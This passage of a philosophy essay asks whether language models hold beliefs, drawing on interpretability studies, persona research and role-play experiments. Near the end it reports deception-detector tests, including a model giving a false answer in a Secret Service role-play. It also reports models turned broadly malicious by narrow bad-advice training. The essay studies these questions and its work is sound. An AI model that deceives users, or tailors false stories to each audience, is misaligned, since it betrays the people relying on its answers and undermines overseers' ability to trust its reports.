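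With one dial, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as high as the answer itself, because the cosine hardly changes near its peak. A faster dial separates the neighbours but gives high scores to some numbers further away. The network therefore adds the scores from several dials. The table shows this for 55 + 71 with two illustrative speeds, though the network itself used five.

| Possible answer | Slow dial (k = 1) | Fast dial (k = 20) | Total |
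|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The researchers checked this account by disabling parts of the network at different stages of training. Disabling the rotation mechanism showed how well the network did from memory, and disabling everything else showed how well the mechanism did by itself. The mechanism had formed before the network's answers to new sums became reliable. Those answers improved fully only once training had removed the memorised sums, which had been interfering with them. For a time, then, the network had an ability that a test of its answers would have missed. Such a test would also have given no hint that the network was using trigonometry.

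If 55 + 71 was among the training examples, the network gave the same answer early and late in training but reached it by two different methods. Beckmann and Queloz describe large language models as mixtures of memorised passages, shallow rules of thumb and more general mechanisms, which may all be at work at the same time. They conclude that we should ask which mechanisms do a particular job and how widely they apply, because a yes-or-no verdict on whether models understand isn't helpful.

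That is good advice about models as a whole, but a definite answer may still be possible for a single belief. A woman who learned at school that 7 × 8 = 56 may recite it from memory and also be able to work it out, and she believes it either way. A model might likewise produce "Paris" partly because a familiar string of words triggers it and partly because its weights link France, capitals and Paris in a way that also serves other tasks. The second route can exist alongside the first, but the first makes the answer "Paris" poor evidence for it. Researchers could look for the second route by disabling one route at a time.

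### Can looking inside settle the matter?

Cappelen and Dever doubt that findings of this kind can show what a model thinks. In one of their examples, four people run a race that ends with exactly one tie, between two of them, and Claude has to say how many results are possible. Claude correctly answers 36, and they believe it reasons its way to the answer even if it doesn't write out any steps. A critic may object that there are no steps inside Claude either, only arithmetic on lists of numbers. Cappelen and Dever reply that finding such steps is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasoning.

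Cappelen and Dever argue that a speaker can follow a rule without applying it as she speaks. They imagine a woman whose brain contains a component that applies the rules of English grammar in full. When she talks, she relies instead on shortcuts, such as recalling a sentence she has heard and swapping a few words. In quiet moments, the component checks what the shortcuts produce and corrects the shortcuts. A scan of her brain as she speaks would show only the shortcuts, yet Cappelen and Dever say that she is following the rules, because the rules have shaped her habits. Other people could even do the checking for her. So a model might be following a rule of logic even if nobody can find it applying the rule at the time.

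This is a good reason not to conclude too much from a failed search, and Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many theories of belief require no particular internal state. But a representationalist would not accept it as an argument about belief, because representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with the right role. The scan can also still be useful, because someone who learned from it that the speaker relied on remembered sentences could predict that she would stumble over sentences unlike any she had heard.

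Cappelen and Dever argue that internal findings aren't sufficient, because researchers supply the labels for what they find. Suppose researchers work out which image most strongly activates one part of a network that recognises animals. The image looks to them like a dog's snout, so they say that this part detects snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the word "snout". Cappelen and Dever add that if a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina fired whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

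The objection is strong against labels that rest only on what a pattern looks like. Interventions give a label more support, because they can show that it is wrong. If a state in the Othello network stands for the colour of the disc on D6, altering it should change the network's moves as the rules of Othello require, and it did. The label "Argentina" would do badly in a similar test, since altering those neurons would presumably change what you said about Aristotle and not about Buenos Aires.

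The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a weaker case. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that it responds to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in many languages, and that its strongest responses are all to that bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that its physical form was the bridge. But the feature never reaches that level in ordinary use, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it normally does.

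The objection still has some force in the Othello case, because an intervention can't separate two descriptions of a state that predict the same effects. The network has only received lists of moves, so one could say that its state is about which moves may follow which, rather than about a disc. To choose between these descriptions, we need a theory of what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Some philosophers appeal to the history of selection that gave the state its function, which for a network would be its training. Cappelen and Dever allow that findings from inside a model, together with philosophical argument of this kind, could support conclusions about what the model thinks.

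They also hold internal findings to a stricter standard than answers. They would agree that correct answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge, yet they treat such answers as good evidence of it. By that standard, an internal state that researchers have found, altered and seen in use is evidence too. It is especially useful against a sceptic who thinks the model looks up its replies or relies on superficial patterns, because it can show that the model does neither.

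Evidence from inside the model won't persuade a follower of Searle. The man in the Chinese Room could keep a board on his desk, covered with counters whose meaning he doesn't know, and consult it before every reply. If someone moved a counter while he wasn't looking, his next reply would change to match, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

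## Which entity would hold the belief

To say that a model believes Paris is the capital of France, we need to know what "the model" refers to. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether the Sun circles the Earth, and it says no. Another user asks the same assistant to play a medieval astronomer, then puts the same question, and it says yes. At least three things might hold a belief here:

- the trained network, which has the same weights in both conversations;
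- the running conversation, meaning the network's processing of one particular exchange;
- the character that the network presents, such as the astronomer or the helpful assistant.

If an actor in a play says that the Sun circles the Earth, the audience can conclude that his character believes it, but not that the actor does. Similarly, we may be able to infer from an answer what the character believes, but not what the network believes. If we counted both answers as the network's beliefs, the network would believe both that the Sun circles the Earth and that it doesn't.

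The problem also affects true answers. An astronomer in fourteenth-century France would have said "Paris" if asked for the capital, and the modern assistant gives the same answer. It fits both roles, so it doesn't show whether anything behind them believes it.

### Role play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the network is always playing a part, so we can't identify its beliefs by what it says out of character. A simple chatbot begins with hidden text that sets the scene. In Shanahan's earlier example, this text introduces BOT as "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and the network continues the script. When someone asks such a character for the capital of France, the best way to stay in character is to answer "Paris". The assistant is therefore as much a role as the astronomer, and there is no true voice behind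 either. On this account, nothing literally has the belief, though the network can play a character who has it.

Shanahan and colleagues add that the character a network plays isn't fixed in advance. They compare this to a chatbot playing twenty questions. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The astronomer may be indefinite in the same way. If he blames the planets for the plague in some versions of a reply and denies that they caused it in others, there was no fact about what he believed until the software generated one of those versions.

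The main difficulty is that their account is about networks that have had only pretraining. They say it is unclear how well the account applies after further training, when the distinction between the network and its characters may start to break down. Developers now train their assistants heavily towards one character. A nurse who has acted patiently at work for 30 years may simply have become patient, and an assistant's usual outlook might likewise be more than a role it plays.

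### The conversation as the believer

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) uses the word "quasi-belief" to ask what the believer would be without first settling whether its beliefs are genuine. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he rejects the network as the believer because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. He also rejects the hardware, because a conversation may pass through several servers, each of which may handle many conversations at once.

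The remaining candidate is the conversation, which Chalmers understands as a thread. Some services switch a conversation from one network to another, for example when a question needs longer reasoning. The thread continues because the new network receives the record of the conversation. On this view, one believer could play the astronomer throughout, even if two networks produced his lines.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), starting from interpretationism. They look for the entity whose behaviour we can predict best by attributing a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires to it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, they choose the single running conversation, and suppose it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals the prompt sets. In the astronomer's case, this suggests that the conversation wants to give the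 user the performance he asked for, and believes all along that the Earth goes round the Sun. We would then expect it to drop the medieval view if the user asked for help with his physics homework.

The character in a conversation can change without instructions, however, which is a difficulty for both views. Chalmers has received many emails from people who think that a conscious being has emerged in their long exchanges with a chatbot, and he calls this kind of character Aura. Beckmann and Butlin object that Goldstein and Lederman's short list of desires doesn't predict Aura well. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these exchanges and largely sidesteps the question of what we are interacting with. The complaint has some force in the astronomer's case, because we can use the idea of a thread to work out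 where a believer begins and ends, but not whether it holds the medieval or the modern view.

### Does anything last through a conversation?

Jonathan Birch denies that any believer persists from one reply to the next. According to *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026), he points out that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and one in Virginia the next. He thinks that only the written record connects the steps, and that this isn't enough to make them parts of one mind.

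Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention provides much richer connections. As a network processes each token, it stores intermediate results that it can use when processing later tokens. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and stores eight sets of results per token in each layer, so when it processes the 101st token it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to the previous 100, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of these links carry something like a plan. When Claude had to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line, a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the new line, which ended with that word.

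When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually has to rebuild the stored results from the written record. If it runs the same network, it gets almost exactly the same results, including the plan for "rabbit". A different network would form its own plan and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that when the network changes, one believer replaces another, so they prefer the single network's conversation to Chalmers's thread as the entity that would hold the belief.

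Their argument is more convincing for plans than for general knowledge. If both networks learned in training that the Earth goes round the Sun, that information is available before and after the switch. Smolin and Wilder's finding about answers that share a piece of reasoning suggests that the conversation matters more for conclusions reached during it.

### The character as the believer

Beckmann and Butlin also consider two views in which characters help determine where one mind ends and another begins. They describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and recorded the models' average activations for each role. In one model, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The main direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. Models also seem to settle into a few stable characters, including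 the helpful assistant, an "evil" character that can appear after training on insecure code, and perhaps Aura.

On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one stable character is active. If the assistant turns into another character, such as Aura, a second mind replaces the first. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in a network that produces such a character, so everyone who talks to the assistant on that network is talking to the same mind. Both views have the advantage that a stable character has more coherent beliefs and values than a conversation that switches between characters.

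Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these views and the view that the whole conversation is one mind. The instance-persona view has the odd result that Aura starts with access to the assistant's earlier thoughts. When an iron rod went through Phineas Gage's brain in 1848, his personality reportedly changed a great deal, but we don't usually say that a new person replaced him. The model-persona view has trouble when two users give the same character conflicting news, since one mind would then believe both reports. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, though the character would believe both at once, in separate conversations.

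The evidence for sharply distinct characters is also preliminary. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin altered a model's stored activations for Aura's earlier replies but left the written conversation unchanged. They asked the model ten times who it was. It always called itself a language model, whereas without the alteration it always called itself a "ghost in the machine". This is good evidence that stored activations help to maintain a character, but it doesn't show that the character is a separate mind.

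The astronomer probably isn't a persona in their sense. They distinguish stable characters from shallower roles, and say that models can play Charles Darwin even though there is no Darwin persona. So on either of their persona views, the believer would be the assistant playing the astronomer.

Keeling and Street make a case that characters can hold beliefs of their own. These characters arise between the user and the network as each predicts the other. On their interpretationist test, a character has beliefs only if attributing them predicts the conversation better than lower-level descriptions do. They admit that some characters fail this test. When Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in Dungeons and Dragons, we can predict her moves from the queen's beliefs, but Roberta's own mind explains them more simply. Keeling and Street think that characters in conversations with chatbots differ from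 the queen in this respect.

The astronomer seems more like the queen. If we suppose that an assistant with modern beliefs is playing him, we can predict both his lines and what will happen when the user ends the game. Their view is more plausible for the ordinary assistant, since no other outlook seems to lie behind it.

### What playing a part changes inside the network

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied cases very like the astronomer's. They had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. With instructions alone, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time. They then used truth probes and follow-up questions to test whether the model had also adopted the character's beliefs. They state that they use "belief" as a convenient shorthand.

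The researchers scaled the probe so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones 1. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of falsehoods the character would have believed by only 0.05. When the researchers had the model state such a falsehood and then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", it stood by the falsehood 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for truths the character would also have accepted. The model often withdrew the claim while staying in character, so the low figure doesn't just mean that it had stopped playing the role.

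Training the model more thoroughly, on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's descriptions of itself, had a larger effect. The trained model defended the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, and the probe score for those beliefs rose by 0.12. The trained model also denied modern truths more often than the original model did. A role can therefore become more like an outlook, depending on how a model learns it.

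Such a change can happen without anyone asking the model to play a character. Sturgeon and colleagues tested models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow kind of bad advice. In the Llama model, the probe score for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. However, these probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, and the evidence from other probes is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which how a model internally marked claims as true or false changed with the character.

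### Lying and pretending

A liar and an actor both say things they believe to be false, but the liar wants her audience to accept them, while the actor's audience knows that she is acting. To decide whether a model is lying, pretending or mistaken, we therefore need to know whose beliefs to compare with its words. The table applies each view to the astronomer.

| Believer | "The Sun circles the Earth" | An example of a lie |
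|---|---|---|
| None, literally (Shanahan and colleagues) | A line in a part | None, though the network can play a liar |
| The network | Pretence, if the network represents the claim as false | Giving the medieval view as fact to mislead a physics student |
| The conversation (Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman) | Pretence, if the whole conversation fits a modern outlook | The same, if the conversation otherwise fits a modern outlook |
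| The assistant character (Beckmann and Butlin's persona views) | Pretence by the assistant | The same, if the assistant character holds the modern view |
| The astronomer (Keeling and Street) | A sincere mistake | Telling a rival that the Earth moves |

Shanahan and colleagues think we can still distinguish kinds of false statement by how the answers vary. If a network is making something up, its answer will vary when the software generates it again. If it is playing an honest character with out-of-date information, the answer will stay much the same. Their example is a network that says France are the World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. A deceptive character will adapt its story to its audience. For instance, a dishonest car dealer will lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its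 age. One person can expose the dealer by posing as each buyer in turn and comparing the answers.

The astronomer would pass this test as honest because he would tell everyone that the Sun circles the Earth. The test can show what a character believes, but not whether the network or the conversation has the same belief.

### Telling sincere answers from performed ones

A simple way to look behind the character a model is playing is to ask it to stop acting. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss an honesty test in which the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility under the White House and must tell the President whether security has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if it were writing a story. Models in such scenarios almost always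 stopped playing the role when the researchers told them they could and asked about their identity.

The method worked less well when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to give up this claim, but telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues suggest that telling Gemini outright that it was Qwen may have changed what it believed about itself. If so, Gemini wasn't lying, just as a patient with amnesia isn't lying when he gives the wrong name because it is on his hospital chart. We therefore can't show that a model is lying just by finding that it says something different in another conversation.

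Telling a model to stop acting also brings back the ordinary assistant, which, according to Shanahan and colleagues, is another role. So even when nobody has asked the model to play a role, a defender of the argument for belief can't assume that its answer is sincere. She has to say whose belief the answer expresses, and show that this believer is still guided by the same information when the role calls for something else.

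For example, a user could ask an assistant to play a man who is convinced that Lyon is the capital of France. During the game, the user could ask it to book a real train ticket to the French capital, without naming the city. If it books a ticket to Paris, it does something the character would not do, which is evidence that the conversation or the network holds the belief that Paris is the capital. If it books a ticket to Lyon and defends the choice after the user has ended the game, the assistant's usual answer "Paris" is poor evidence of what this conversation believes.
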